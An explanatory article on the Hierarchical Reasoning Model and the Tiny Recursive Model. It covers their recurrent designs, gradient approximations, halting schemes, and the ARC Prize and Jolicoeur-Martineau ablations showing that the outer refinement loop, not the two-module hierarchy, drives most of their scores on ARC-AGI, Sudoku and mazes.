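# The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI puzzles

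## June 2025: the puzzles and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small neural network for solving puzzles laid out on a grid. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published it in June 2025. The network has 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while some of the language models it competed with have hundreds of billions. It runs the same few layers over a puzzle many times, revising a draft answer as it goes. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a similar but even smaller network. Both networks drew interest mostly for their scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that people can usually solve but that were much harder for AI systems of the time.

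In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that HRM outscored much larger language models on ARC-AGI after training on about 1,000 examples, with no pretraining on text and no worked reasoning to imitate. They also reported nearly perfect results on hard Sudoku and on finding the shortest path through large mazes. Sapient Intelligence (2025) went further in a July press release, quoting its founder and chief executive, Guan Wang: "Our model actually thinks and reasons like a person". ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that discussions of the paper on X drew more than 4 million views.

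### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI task starts with two or three demonstration pairs, each an input grid and its correct output grid. Grids can be as large as 30×30 cells. A single unstated rule turns every input into its output, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new test input. The solver gets two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. The pass@2 score is the share of puzzles solved this way. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder tasks that chain several steps together or make the rule depend on context. Anyone can download the public evaluation set of either version, while ARC Prize holds back a semi-private set to verify claims. HRM became known for its scores on the public tasks.

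Wang and colleagues built Sudoku-Extreme because they thought the usual Sudoku collections were too easy. Simple techniques that place one digit at a time can solve the most popular dataset, and even puzzles with the minimum of 17 clues can often be solved directly. They combined 1,149,158 such puzzles with 3,104,157 that Sudoku enthusiasts rate as very hard. They used 90% of the pool for training and 10% for testing, and made sure that no test puzzle was a disguised copy of a training puzzle. To measure difficulty, they counted how often a fast solver program had to backtrack after a guess. Sudoku-Extreme averages 22 backtracks per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a recent handmade set. The main experiment used only 1,000 of the training puzzles.

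Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 mazes whose shortest route from start to goal is longer than 110 steps, with 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. A valid route that is longer than necessary counts as a failure. Like the other two tests, Maze-Hard gives no partial credit, so a network that labels nearly all of a maze's 900 cells correctly still scores zero on that maze.

### The argument for depth

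A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, so it performs the same number of successive steps on a hard problem as on an easy one. Wang and colleagues begin from complexity theory, which places such fixed-depth networks among classes of shallow circuits (AC⁰ and TC⁰) that theorists believe cannot handle every problem solvable in polynomial time. Language models work around this limit with chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps so that each token adds another pass through the stack. Wang and colleagues call this "a crutch". One wrong step in the text can make everything after it wrong, and the method needs a lot of training data and tokens.

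"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" supports the argument with a Sudoku experiment. Making a transformer wider did not improve its accuracy, and making it deeper helped only until its accuracy leveled off well below 100%. An eight-layer transformer the same size as HRM solved 16.9% of the puzzles, even after training on the full collection of millions.

The obvious way to add depth without adding parameters is recurrence, which applies the same layers repeatedly to a latent state, the set of vectors that the network updates at each step. But in plain recurrent networks this state tends to settle quickly. Each update changes it less than the one before, and eventually further steps have almost no effect.

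HRM runs two recurrent modules at different speeds to keep its state from settling too early. The fast, low-level L-module updates its state several times while the state of the slow, high-level H-module stays fixed. The H-module then uses the result to update once. That changes one of the L-module's inputs, so the L-module starts moving towards a new stable state. Wang and colleagues call this "hierarchical convergence". In their plots of how far the states moved at each step, an ordinary recurrent network nearly stopped changing within a few steps. HRM's L-module changed sharply after each H-module update and then settled, while the H-module converged slowly over the whole run.

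"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" also describes HRM as computationally universal, able to simulate any Turing machine given enough memory and time. That is true of the idealised design, but the tested network stops after at most 16 passes, so it still has a fixed limit on depth, though a much higher one.

The inspiration came from neuroscience. Higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer timescales than sensory areas do, and Wang and colleagues looked for a trace of the same order in HRM. Their measure was the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a cloud of activity really spreads over:

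PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is 10 if the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, and 1 if it all lies along one line. Over 100 Sudoku puzzles, the trained H-module's state had a ratio of 89.95 and the L-module's 30.22. In an untrained copy with random weights, the two were almost equal, at 40.75 and 42.09. The trained H-module's ratio is about 3 times the L-module's, close to the 2.25 to 1 that neuroscientists measured between high and low areas of the mouse cortex. Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is "correlational" and leaves open whether the network needs the difference. A simpler possible explanation is that HRM decodes its answer from the H-module's state alone, and a state that has to encode a hundred different solved grids will probably vary in more directions than one that holds intermediate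 work.

### One forward pass

HRM has four trainable parts: an input embedding, the L-module, the H-module and an output head. The embedding flattens the grid into a row of cells and turns each cell into a vector of 512 numbers. Each module is a four-layer transformer in which every cell can use information from every other cell. Each module also keeps a state of the same shape as the embedded puzzle. The output head converts the H-module's state into a prediction for every cell at once, whereas a language model has to produce a grid one token at a time.

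Write x for the embedded puzzle, z_L and z_H for the two states, and f_L and f_H for the two modules. The modules combine their inputs by adding them:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

Only the L-module receives the puzzle directly. Let n be the number of L-updates in a cycle and T the number of cycles in a forward pass. HRM's experiments used n = 2 and T = 2, as Jolicoeur-Martineau sets out, so a pass consists of six updates:

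| Update | Module | What it computes | Gradient in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x) | no |
| 2 | L | z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x) | no |
| 3 | H | z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H) | no |
| 4 | L | z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x) | no |
| 5 | L | z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x) | yes |
| 6 | H | z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H) | yes |

Updates 1, 2, 4 and 5 use the same L-module with the same weights, and updates 3 and 6 use the same H-module. After the sixth update, the output head produces an answer. The effect of having two modules is a separate question from the effect of repeating the updates. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) later matched HRM on Sudoku with a recurrent transformer that has only one state.

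Wang and colleagues also decode a run's intermediate states into draft answers, using one provisional H-update and the output head. In the examples they show, the maze drafts begin with several candidate routes at once and then lose the blocked and roundabout ones. The Sudoku drafts look to them like a depth-first search that backs out of dead ends, and the ARC-AGI drafts like steady small improvements. They offer these as impressions and leave it to further work to determine which algorithm the network actually runs.

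### The one-step gradient

The last column of the table shows the most unusual part of HRM's training. Training a network means computing the gradient, which is how its error would change with each weight, and adjusting the weights accordingly. The standard method for a recurrent network is backpropagation through time, which stores every intermediate state and works backwards through all of them, so memory use grows with the number of steps. HRM backpropagates only through the last update of each module and treats everything earlier as a constant, so memory use stays the same however long the network runs.

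Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut with the mathematics of deep equilibrium models, which are networks defined by the point at which their state stops changing. Let F stand for one full round of updates and θ for the weights, and suppose the state has reached a fixed point z*, where another round changes nothing:

z* = F(z*, θ)

A change in θ moves z* in two ways. It alters F directly, and it also shifts the z* that goes into F. Differentiating both sides gives

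dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state. Collecting terms gives the result that the implicit function theorem guarantees whenever F is smooth and I − J has an inverse:

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

No history of earlier states appears in this formula, which is its attraction: the path by which the network reached the fixed point has dropped out. But inverting a large matrix is expensive. When J is small enough, the inverse equals the series I + J + J² + J³ + …, and the one-step gradient keeps only the first term:

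(I − J)⁻¹ ≈ I, and so dz*/dθ ≈ ∂F/∂θ

A one-variable example shows the error this introduces. The update z ← 0.5z + θ settles where z = 0.5z + θ, which is at z = 2θ, so the true derivative of the settled state with respect to θ is 2. The full series gives the same value, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The shortcut counts only the direct effect of θ in the last update and gives 1. This has the right sign but half the correct size, which a larger learning rate would fix.

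The error is harder to correct when the state has many dimensions. Suppose J is 0.9 along one direction of the state and 0 along another. The exact formula multiplies the first component of the gradient by 10 and the second by 1, while the shortcut multiplies both by 1. The shortcut's step can therefore point in a different direction from the true gradient, which no single learning rate can correct. The approximation is good when J is small, meaning the state has little influence on its own next value.

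HRM applies the shortcut twice, first to the H-module's fixed point and then to the L-module's, so the error signal travels from the output head through the last H-update and the last L-update to the input embedding. This assumes that the states have settled by then. Four updates are very few for that, and Ren and Liu (2026) later found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the assumption can fail in practice.

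### Deep supervision and halting

One forward pass has 24 layers of computation, because it runs two cycles of three updates each and every update has four layers. HRM gets most of its depth from running up to 16 passes in a row, in what ARC Prize calls the outer loop. Each pass takes the same puzzle and starts from the latent state of the previous pass.

In training, each of these passes ends with a lesson of its own, a scheme known as deep supervision. The network makes a complete prediction, the training program compares it with the correct grid, and the weights change at once. The program then cuts the state loose from the calculation that produced it and hands it to the next pass as a plain starting value, so the error of pass 5 sends no gradient back into pass 4. The effective depth over a full run comes to

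4 layers × (2 + 1) updates × 2 cycles × 16 passes = 384 layers

while the gradient never has to cross more than the eight layers of the last two updates in a pass.

Because the passes are trained separately, no pass learns to set up a later one. Each learns only to get as close as it can to the finished answer from its starting state. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compare this to training an image-diffusion model, which learns to recover a clean picture from a noisy one, with HRM's half-finished latent state in place of the noisy picture. In their view, the method looks new compared with older recurrent networks but fairly routine compared with diffusion.

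Running 16 passes on every training puzzle would be slow and would delay the network's training on other puzzles, so HRM has a halting mechanism, which Wang and colleagues call adaptive computation time (ACT). After each pass, a small extra output called the Q-head takes the H-module's state and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, one for halting and one for continuing. The loop stops when the halt value is higher, or after 16 passes. For example, if the values after the third pass were 0.4 for halting and 0.7 for continuing, the network would run a fourth pass.

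The Q-head learns by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method for estimating the eventual reward of an action. Halting earns 1 if the whole grid is correct and 0 otherwise, so the halt value estimates the chance that the current answer is right. Continuing earns no immediate reward, and the target for the continue value is the larger of the two values that the Q-head gives after the next pass, except at the limit, where the target is the next halt value. The released code computes this target by running another forward pass, which adds computation to each training step. Training also needs some long runs, so with a small probability the program draws a minimum number of passes at random, from 2 up to the limit, and ignores any earlier signal to stop.

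These targets don't penalize extra passes, so by their definitions alone, the model should halt only when another pass would make a correct answer less likely. In practice, it stopped early very often. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that training on Sudoku-Extreme averaged fewer than two passes per puzzle. When the model halts on a puzzle, a new one takes its place in the batch.

Ge and colleagues found that the released code almost always runs every puzzle for the maximum number of passes, so the mechanism hardly matters at test time. Wang and colleagues reported, however, that running extra passes after training could help. On Sudoku, a network trained with a limit of eight passes became more accurate when it ran for 16. On ARC-AGI the extra passes helped very little, which Wang and colleagues thought was because the solutions need only a few transformations.

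### The scores of 2025

These are the results that made HRM's name, in per cent of test puzzles solved. All the HRM figures come from training on the small datasets:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (27 million parameters) | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| Single-pass transformer of the same size | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini-high | 34.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
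| Anthropic Claude 3.7 (8K setting) | 21.2 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) | 15.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

HRM solved 55.0% of the Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, which does not fit the headline claim. Both the paper's abstract and Sapient Intelligence's announcement put "near-perfect" or "nearly perfect" Sudoku solving next to the figure of 1,000 training examples. The near-perfect result came from a different experiment, in which Wang and colleagues trained HRM on all 3,831,994 puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme-Full. HRM's 74.5% on the mazes was not near-perfect either, but it was a large advance on the earlier work that they could find in the literature. There, a transformer with 175 million parameters, trained on a million mazes of the same size, solved fewer than 20% even with 64 tries at each.

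The language models' zeros are weaker evidence than they look. HRM was trained on the same kinds of puzzles it was tested on, with a separate network for each benchmark, and could do nothing else. The language models were general systems that received the Sudokus and mazes through their public interfaces, without such training. The zeros show that chain of thought, as it stood in early 2025, did not enable these models to complete a long search, but they are little evidence of how a large model would do after the same training.

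The scores on ARC-AGI are closer, but the test conditions differed there too. Wang and colleagues took the language models' scores from ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which uses hidden tasks, but scored HRM themselves on public ones. HRM's training data also included the demonstration pairs from the tasks it was tested on, with a learned label identifying each puzzle, and its final answers came from a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. Its lead over language models was short-lived. By the autumn, xAI's Grok 4 stood at 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, and the best entry in the 2025 prize competition reached 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

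The second row of the table is more useful than the language models for judging what HRM's design contributes. The single-pass transformer in that row had the same number of parameters and the same training data as HRM, but scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to HRM's 40.3%. Wang and colleagues credited the hierarchical architecture together with adaptive halting. But their comparison introduced the two modules and the repeated passes at the same time, and the paper has no ablation table, which would show results with one component removed at a time. The improvement could have come from either change.

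## August to October 2025: tests that credited the outer loop

On 15 August 2025, ARC Prize published an analysis of HRM. The foundation scored the network on hidden tasks, then changed parts of the method and measured how each change affected the score. Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led the work. Several of the results depend on the unusual way HRM learns an ARC-AGI task.

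### How HRM learns a task

Liao and Gu (2025) describe an ARC-AGI-1 task they call "Color the Boxes" in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Light blue lines divide each input grid into nine boxes. In the output, the middle box is magenta, the corner boxes are black, and the side boxes are red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. A person or a language model receives all the demonstration pairs for such a task at once.

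HRM receives each demonstration pair separately. If Color the Boxes were an evaluation task, HRM's training program would turn each of its pairs into its own training example, with the input grid as the question and the output grid as the answer. An input grid alone gives no clue to the rule, so the program puts a learned vector, the puzzle-ID embedding, in front of it. All the pairs of a task share this vector, and training adjusts it along with the network's weights until the vector for Color the Boxes makes the network colour boxes. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* that this vector is the only link between a task's demonstrations and its test input.

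The program also makes up to 1,000 altered copies of every task. It rotates or flips the grids, swaps colours other than black, and during training shifts the pattern around the 30×30 canvas. Many of these changes alter the rule. For example, after a quarter turn clockwise, the red box is on the right and the green one is at the bottom. Each rotated, flipped or recoloured copy therefore has its own ID, which combines a code for the task with one for the alteration.

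For ARC-AGI-1, Wang and colleagues assembled 960 tasks: 400 from the benchmark's training set, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 in the public evaluation set. They trained on only the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks. The "1,000 examples" in the headline claim are therefore tasks. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count 3,988 original pairs, or about 3.63 million with the altered copies.

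They also count 27.3 million parameters in the network and another 448.7 million in the table of puzzle-ID vectors, enough for about 876,000 vectors of 512 numbers each. HRM's advertised size of 27 million leaves out this table. Each prediction uses only one vector from it, so the part that does the computing is small, but HRM can store much more information about particular tasks than its advertised size suggests.

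At test time, the program makes the same kinds of altered copies of the test input, and the network solves each one under the matching ID. The program then restores every answer to the original orientation and colours and counts identical grids. The two most common grids become HRM's two attempts. In the version that Neri and colleagues examined, the network's halting values break ties.

HRM trains on the evaluation tasks, but only on the pairs that every solver is allowed to use. The training data does not include the correct output for the test input, and ARC Prize found no leak.

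HRM also can't attempt a task that was missing from its training run, because it has no trained vector for it. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) tried to add new tasks to TRM, which uses the same scheme, by giving them new vectors and training on their demonstration pairs. Training only the vectors gave a score near zero. Training all the weights worked much better, and a network adapted during the 2025 competition reached 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. This suggests that learning a new task requires changing the shared weights, not just finding a vector that selects a rule the network has already learned.

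ARC Prize asked HRM's developers, Wang and colleagues, why they didn't supply the examples directly. They replied that this would be a complex engineering challenge. They also said that supplying the examples had worked well in earlier versions on larger ARC-like datasets, but that puzzle embeddings did significantly better on ARC-AGI, where data is scarce. ARC Prize did not repeat that comparison, and Sapient Intelligence appears to have made no fuller public reply. It remained unclear how much the embedding itself contributed to the score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) later examined that question for TRM.

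### The score on hidden tasks

On 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1, HRM scored 32%, which ARC Prize called impressive for the model's size. The run took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50, or $1.48 a task. That is relatively expensive for such a small network, because every test includes a training run. On 120 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2% at $1.68 a task, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

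ARC Prize reported that HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, 9 points above its 32% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize had expected a small drop, since nobody has matched the two sets for difficulty, and considered this one on the high side of normal variation. If HRM had been overfitted to the public tasks, its hidden score might have fallen to 10% or less. The drop is also weak evidence of a problem because, with only 100 tasks, a score of 32% has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

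HRM scored 2% on the hidden set of ARC-AGI-2, compared with the 5.0% that Wang and colleagues reported on the public set. The two sets are matched for difficulty, but the gap is only three or four tasks.

### The hierarchy and the outer loop

To test the hierarchy, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, even though ARC Prize had not tuned the transformer's settings. The two performed equally well with a single pass. HRM outperformed the transformer with more passes, but its lead shrank again as the number of passes grew. ARC Prize also varied the number of L- and H-updates in HRM. Using more or fewer than the original two of each made the results worse.

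The outer loop had a much larger effect. ARC Prize trained versions of HRM with different limits on the number of passes. Allowing a second pass, which adds one round of refinement, raised the score on the public evaluation set by 13 points. Allowing eight passes doubled the single-pass score.

These results also account for the "more than twofold" gain (in fact slightly less) that Wang and colleagues reported over a single-pass transformer. That comparison changed the hierarchy and the outer loop at once. ARC Prize's experiments fill in the two missing combinations:

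| Network | One pass | Repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 21.0% | about 5 points below HRM |
| HRM | level with the transformer | 40.3% |

Adding the hierarchy without the loop gained almost nothing, and adding the loop without the hierarchy gained most of the difference.

The remaining 5 points may not come from the hierarchy either. ARC Prize matched the two networks in parameters but not in computation. HRM applies its layers repeatedly within each pass, so it uses more computation than a transformer that applies its layers once. ARC Prize acknowledged that this might explain part of the gap. A transformer with the same computation per pass would have been a better control.

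The loop's contribution on ARC-AGI is also somewhat uncertain. Shakhvalieva and colleagues later trained a non-recurrent network that solved 33.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 21.0% for the original baseline. They list HRM at 40.3%, the same figure that Wang and colleagues published. If a single-pass network can score this high, the original baseline was probably weak, and doubling overstates the loop's effect. The gap was much wider on Sudoku, where their non-recurrent network solved 18.3% of the puzzles and HRM solved 50.0%.

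ARC Prize next asked whether the loop helps during training or when the network answers. It trained one HRM with up to 16 passes and tested it with limits of 1, 4, 8 and 16. It compared the results with those of networks that had the same limit in training and testing. When both had a single pass at test time, the network trained with up to 16 scored more than 15 points higher than the one trained with 1. It could not refine its answer, so the advantage must lie in its learned weights. Extra passes at test time made much less difference, which fits Wang and colleagues' own finding that more computation then hardly helps on ARC-AGI.

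The loop may help partly by acting as data augmentation, though ARC Prize did not test this. A single-pass network starts every training example from the same latent state. Deep supervision trains the network to reach the same answer from many half-finished states, which may reduce memorisation of the training grids.

The halting mechanism mattered less. It reduced the number of passes during training and improved the score, but the result was within a few points of a run with a fixed 16 passes. The Universal Transformer, introduced in 2018, already ran a transformer's layers in a loop and had a form of adaptive halting. Wang and colleagues cite it as a predecessor.

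### Learning from the test tasks

ARC Prize also tested how much HRM learns from tasks outside the evaluation set. It removed the 400 training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks, and trained HRM only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of the 41% it scored when trained on the full data.

In its summary, ARC Prize attributes most of the performance to "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". A solution here is a way of getting from input to output that fits a task's demonstrations. The network stores this in its weights but never trains on the test answers, so it still has to apply the solution correctly to a new grid. ARC Prize compares the process to program synthesis, with gradient descent writing the program into the weights. Nobody can read such a program as an explicit rule, and for this reason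 ARC Prize suspects that the approach will not generalise.

The closest relative it found was CompressARC, introduced by Liao and Gu in "ARC-AGI Without Pretraining". CompressARC trains a new, randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle alone. The training aims to find the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the test input, while leaving the test output free. A short description has to exploit the regularities in the known grids, so the output that comes with it will probably follow the same rule as those grids.

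Searching through all possible descriptions would take far too long. Liao and Gu instead train a network to produce the complete puzzle from a random input z, and minimise an estimate of the description's length:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(network output, known grids)

The first term measures how much information z carries about the puzzle by comparing z's learned distribution, which has mean μ and covariance Σ, to plain noise. The second measures how much more information it would take to correct the network's errors on the known grids. If the network copied every cell into z, it would make almost no errors, but the first term would be large. The total is small only when z holds a compact summary from which the network can rebuild the grids.

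In the puzzle Color the Boxes, for example, CompressARC's answer had the light blue lines in the right places after 50 training steps. The side boxes had the correct colours after 350 steps, and the answer had stopped improving by step 1,500. Liao and Gu then examined the information left in z and found the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is most of what a person would need to write down the rule.

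CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. A U-Net, a standard image network, solved only 0.75% when it was also trained on each puzzle alone, so training on the test puzzle is not enough by itself. CompressARC also has the compression objective and an architecture that Liao and Gu designed by hand for puzzle grids. This architecture treats rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike from the start, whereas HRM has to learn to do this from altered copies.

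ARC Prize's reduced run was still easier than CompressARC's test, because HRM could learn from 399 other evaluation tasks. ARC Prize did not have time to run a stricter experiment that trained a separate HRM on each task, but guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's, which it gave as 21%. If that guess is right, it weakens ARC Prize's conclusion that learning across tasks has limited benefits. HRM's score would rise from about 21% with one task to 31% with all the evaluation tasks and 41% with the full data, so learning across tasks would account for about half of the 41%.

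The closest published test appears to be *How to Train Your HRM*, from the 2026 ICLR conference. It divides training into three stages: pretraining on the available tasks, fine-tuning on the evaluation tasks, and "overfitting" a separate copy of the network to each task. When time at the test stage was limited, it worked best to spend at least twice as much of it on fine-tuning as on the separate copies. This is some evidence that training on many tasks together helps. But the separate copies are trained after the shared stages, so the study does not show what HRM could learn from one task alone.

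In its last set of experiments, ARC Prize varied the number of altered copies of each task. HRM did almost as well with 300 copies as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within 4% of the best result. The copies were more useful as training data than as votes, since a network trained on many copies did only slightly worse when fewer were used in the final vote. ARC Prize could not test a vote with more copies than the network had trained on, because each copy needed a trained ID.

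### Sudoku without the H-module

Sudoku is a simpler test of the architecture than ARC-AGI, because every puzzle has the same rules and the network doesn't have to infer them from examples. In October 2025, Ge and colleagues removed HRM's H-module and enlarged the L-module from four layers to eight, which kept the total number of layers the same. The new network updated a single latent state once per pass, so it was in effect an ordinary eight-layer transformer inside HRM's outer loop. It performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and training took 1 hour and 48 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 4 hours and 21 minutes for HRM.

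This is stronger evidence against the hierarchy than ARC Prize's comparison, at least for Sudoku. The networks again differed in computation, but the simpler one matched HRM while running 8 layers per pass to HRM's 24, so extra computation can't explain why it was competitive. Results on other puzzles are less uniform, and when Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared shared with separate modules in 2026, neither was better in every case.

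Ge and colleagues compare HRM more specifically to a consistency model, a later variant of the diffusion model. A classical diffusion model removes a little noise at a time, while a consistency model learns to jump from any level of noise straight to the clean picture and can produce good images in two to four steps. HRM's training is similar to a consistency model's because each pass is trained to produce the finished grid directly. Ge and colleagues found that a well-trained HRM could solve some Sudokus in as few as two to four passes. They find this surprising, since a person would normally fill in such a puzzle cell by cell.

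The comparison also weakens one argument for HRM's resemblance to the brain. Wang and colleagues considered HRM more biologically plausible than ordinary recurrent networks because it avoids backpropagation through time. Diffusion models avoid it too, so they are equally plausible on this point. Both HRM and diffusion models still send errors backwards through the layers of a deep network, which may also be hard for a brain to do.

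Finally, Ge and colleagues used the learned halting signal at test time, although the released code almost always ignores it. They tried stopping when the halt value passed a threshold, and when its lead over the continue value passed a threshold. Neither rule improved accuracy, and running every puzzle for the maximum number of passes worked best. They therefore asked whether HRM is recurrent or a very deep feedforward network. When the number of passes is fixed, the difference is mostly in how the model is described, because the whole run is equivalent to a very deep network that reuses its weights.

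## October 2025: the Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung SAIL Montréal, designed TRM after reading an analysis in which ARC Prize credited most of HRM's gain to the outer loop. TRM keeps that loop and deep supervision but changes most of the computation inside each pass.

### Objections to HRM

HRM's one-step gradient assumes that its states have settled at a fixed point. Deep equilibrium models run a solver until they are close to that point, but HRM stops after four updates. Wang and colleagues supported their assumption with a plot from a much longer run, with seven cycles of seven fast updates each. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that even in this plot, the slow state kept changing at every step. The fast state was still far from settled after one update in the last cycle, which is where HRM starts computing gradients.

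She also tried replacing TRM's recursion with a solver that iterates towards a fixed point, so that the assumption would hold. Training slowed and the network generalised less well, so these networks' success does not seem to depend on reaching a fixed point.

Her second objection is that HRM's halting method needs an extra forward pass to compute the continue value. This doubles the number of forward passes per weight update, which uses up part of the time saved by moving on early from solved puzzles.

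She also found the neuroscience argument unhelpful for understanding the design. Without an ablation table, a reader could not tell which parts helped, or why the model needed two latent states rather than one or three.

### An answer and a working memory

In Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler account, the H-module's state is the network's current answer, stored as vectors, and the L-module's state is its working memory. In one Sudoku example, she passed both states of a trained model through the output head. The H-module's state decoded to a nearly finished grid, while the L-module's state decoded to a jumble with digits repeated along rows.

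TRM therefore calls the answer y and the working memory z. Without z, the network would lose track of how it arrived at its answer. Without y, it would have to keep the answer in z, which would leave less room for intermediate work. The new names do not change the computation by themselves, but they do suggest that the two modules could be one. TRM uses a single network f for both jobs:

z ← f(x + y + z)

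y ← f(y + z)

The network receives the embedded puzzle x only when it is updating z, and the presence or absence of x is enough to indicate which task to perform.

One cycle updates z six times and then y once, so n = 6. A forward pass runs three cycles, so T = 3. The first two cycles improve y and z without gradients. The third starts from the improved values, and training backpropagates through all seven of its updates. The output head then turns y into a grid. Deep supervision and the outer loop work as in HRM, with at most 16 passes.

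| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | two, with four layers each | one, with two layers |
| Updates per cycle | 2 fast, 1 slow | 6 of z, 1 of y |
| Cycles per pass | 2 | 3 |
| Network applications per pass | 6 | 21 |
| Applications with gradients | 2 | 7 |
| Layers per pass | 24 | 42 |
| Layers over 16 passes | 384 | 672 |
| Forward passes per weight update | 2 | 1 |

TRM still doesn't compute the full gradient, because it treats the y and z that enter the third cycle as constants. Unlike HRM, it doesn't rely on convergence to justify this approximation. Deep supervision trains the network to improve whatever y and z it receives, so the earlier cycles only have to supply a better starting point.

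The longer chain recovers more of the true derivative. In the earlier example, z ← 0.5z + θ, the true derivative of the settled state was 2. The last update alone gave 1, and seven updates give 1.98. Along a direction where J is 0.9, the true factor is 10, and seven updates give 5.2, compared with 1 from the last update alone. The longer chain also needs more memory, because training has to store every update in the third cycle. Raising n therefore uses more memory, while raising T mostly adds time.

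### Halting, averaging and attention

TRM drops HRM's continue value, so it needs no second pass. It keeps a single halting output, q, which estimates the probability that the current grid is completely correct. The loss is −log q when the grid is right and −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. During training, the program moves on to another puzzle once q exceeds one half. When Jolicoeur-Martineau removed this early stopping, generalisation dropped significantly, probably because the network spent too long on the same puzzles.

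McGovern found that on ARC-AGI-2 the halting output learned to recognise solved training examples but not solved test grids, so it could not help choose between candidate answers.

TRM also keeps a running average of its weights, known as an exponential moving average. After each training step, the average w̄ moves slightly towards the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.999 w̄ + 0.001 w

This smooths out sudden changes. HRM tended to overfit small datasets and then diverge, and Jolicoeur-Martineau found that averaging prevented such collapses.

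The last change applies only to some versions of TRM. In a transformer, self-attention calculates how much each cell should draw on every other cell for each new input. TRM's attention-free version instead uses a small network that mixes information across the grid, with the same learned weights between positions for every input. A matrix linking all 81 cells of a Sudoku is small, with 6,561 entries, but one for a 30×30 grid has 810,000.

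### The Sudoku ablations

The attention-free TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme after training on 1,000 puzzles, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Both networks saw many more grids than that, because the training program made 1,000 shuffled versions of each puzzle that kept the rules intact. Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part of TRM at a time:

| Version | Sudoku-Extreme, % solved |
|---|---|
| TRM, attention-free, n = 6, T = 3 | 87.4 |
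| HRM's halting method, with a second pass | 86.1 |
| Two separate networks | 82.4 |
| No weight averaging | 79.9 |
| Four layers, n = 3 | 79.5 |
| Seven latent features | 77.6 |
| Self-attention | 74.7 |
| Fewer recursions, n = 2, T = 2 | 73.7 |
| One latent feature | 71.9 |
| One-step gradient | 56.5 |

Returning to the one-step gradient lowers TRM's accuracy by 31 points, to about HRM's level, even with every other improvement in place. Using self-attention and using fewer recursions each lower it by about 13 points. Together these losses exceed TRM's 32-point lead over HRM, so the parts evidently depend on one another, and the losses are not separate shares of the lead. The table has just one accuracy for each version, so the smallest differences are hard to interpret. Jolicoeur-Martineau does not treat the 1.3-point difference between the halting methods as significant.

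More recursion did little to improve HRM's accuracy on Sudoku. Across seven combinations of n and T, its best score was 62.3%. TRM scored 63.2% with one cycle of only two z-updates, and 87.4% with the standard settings. Beyond those settings its accuracy fell slightly, to 84.2% with n = 8 and T = 4, and training ran out of memory with n = 12. So inner recursion can greatly improve accuracy on Sudoku, at least when the gradient passes through more of it. This doesn't contradict ARC Prize's findings, which concern HRM's recursion on ARC-AGI.

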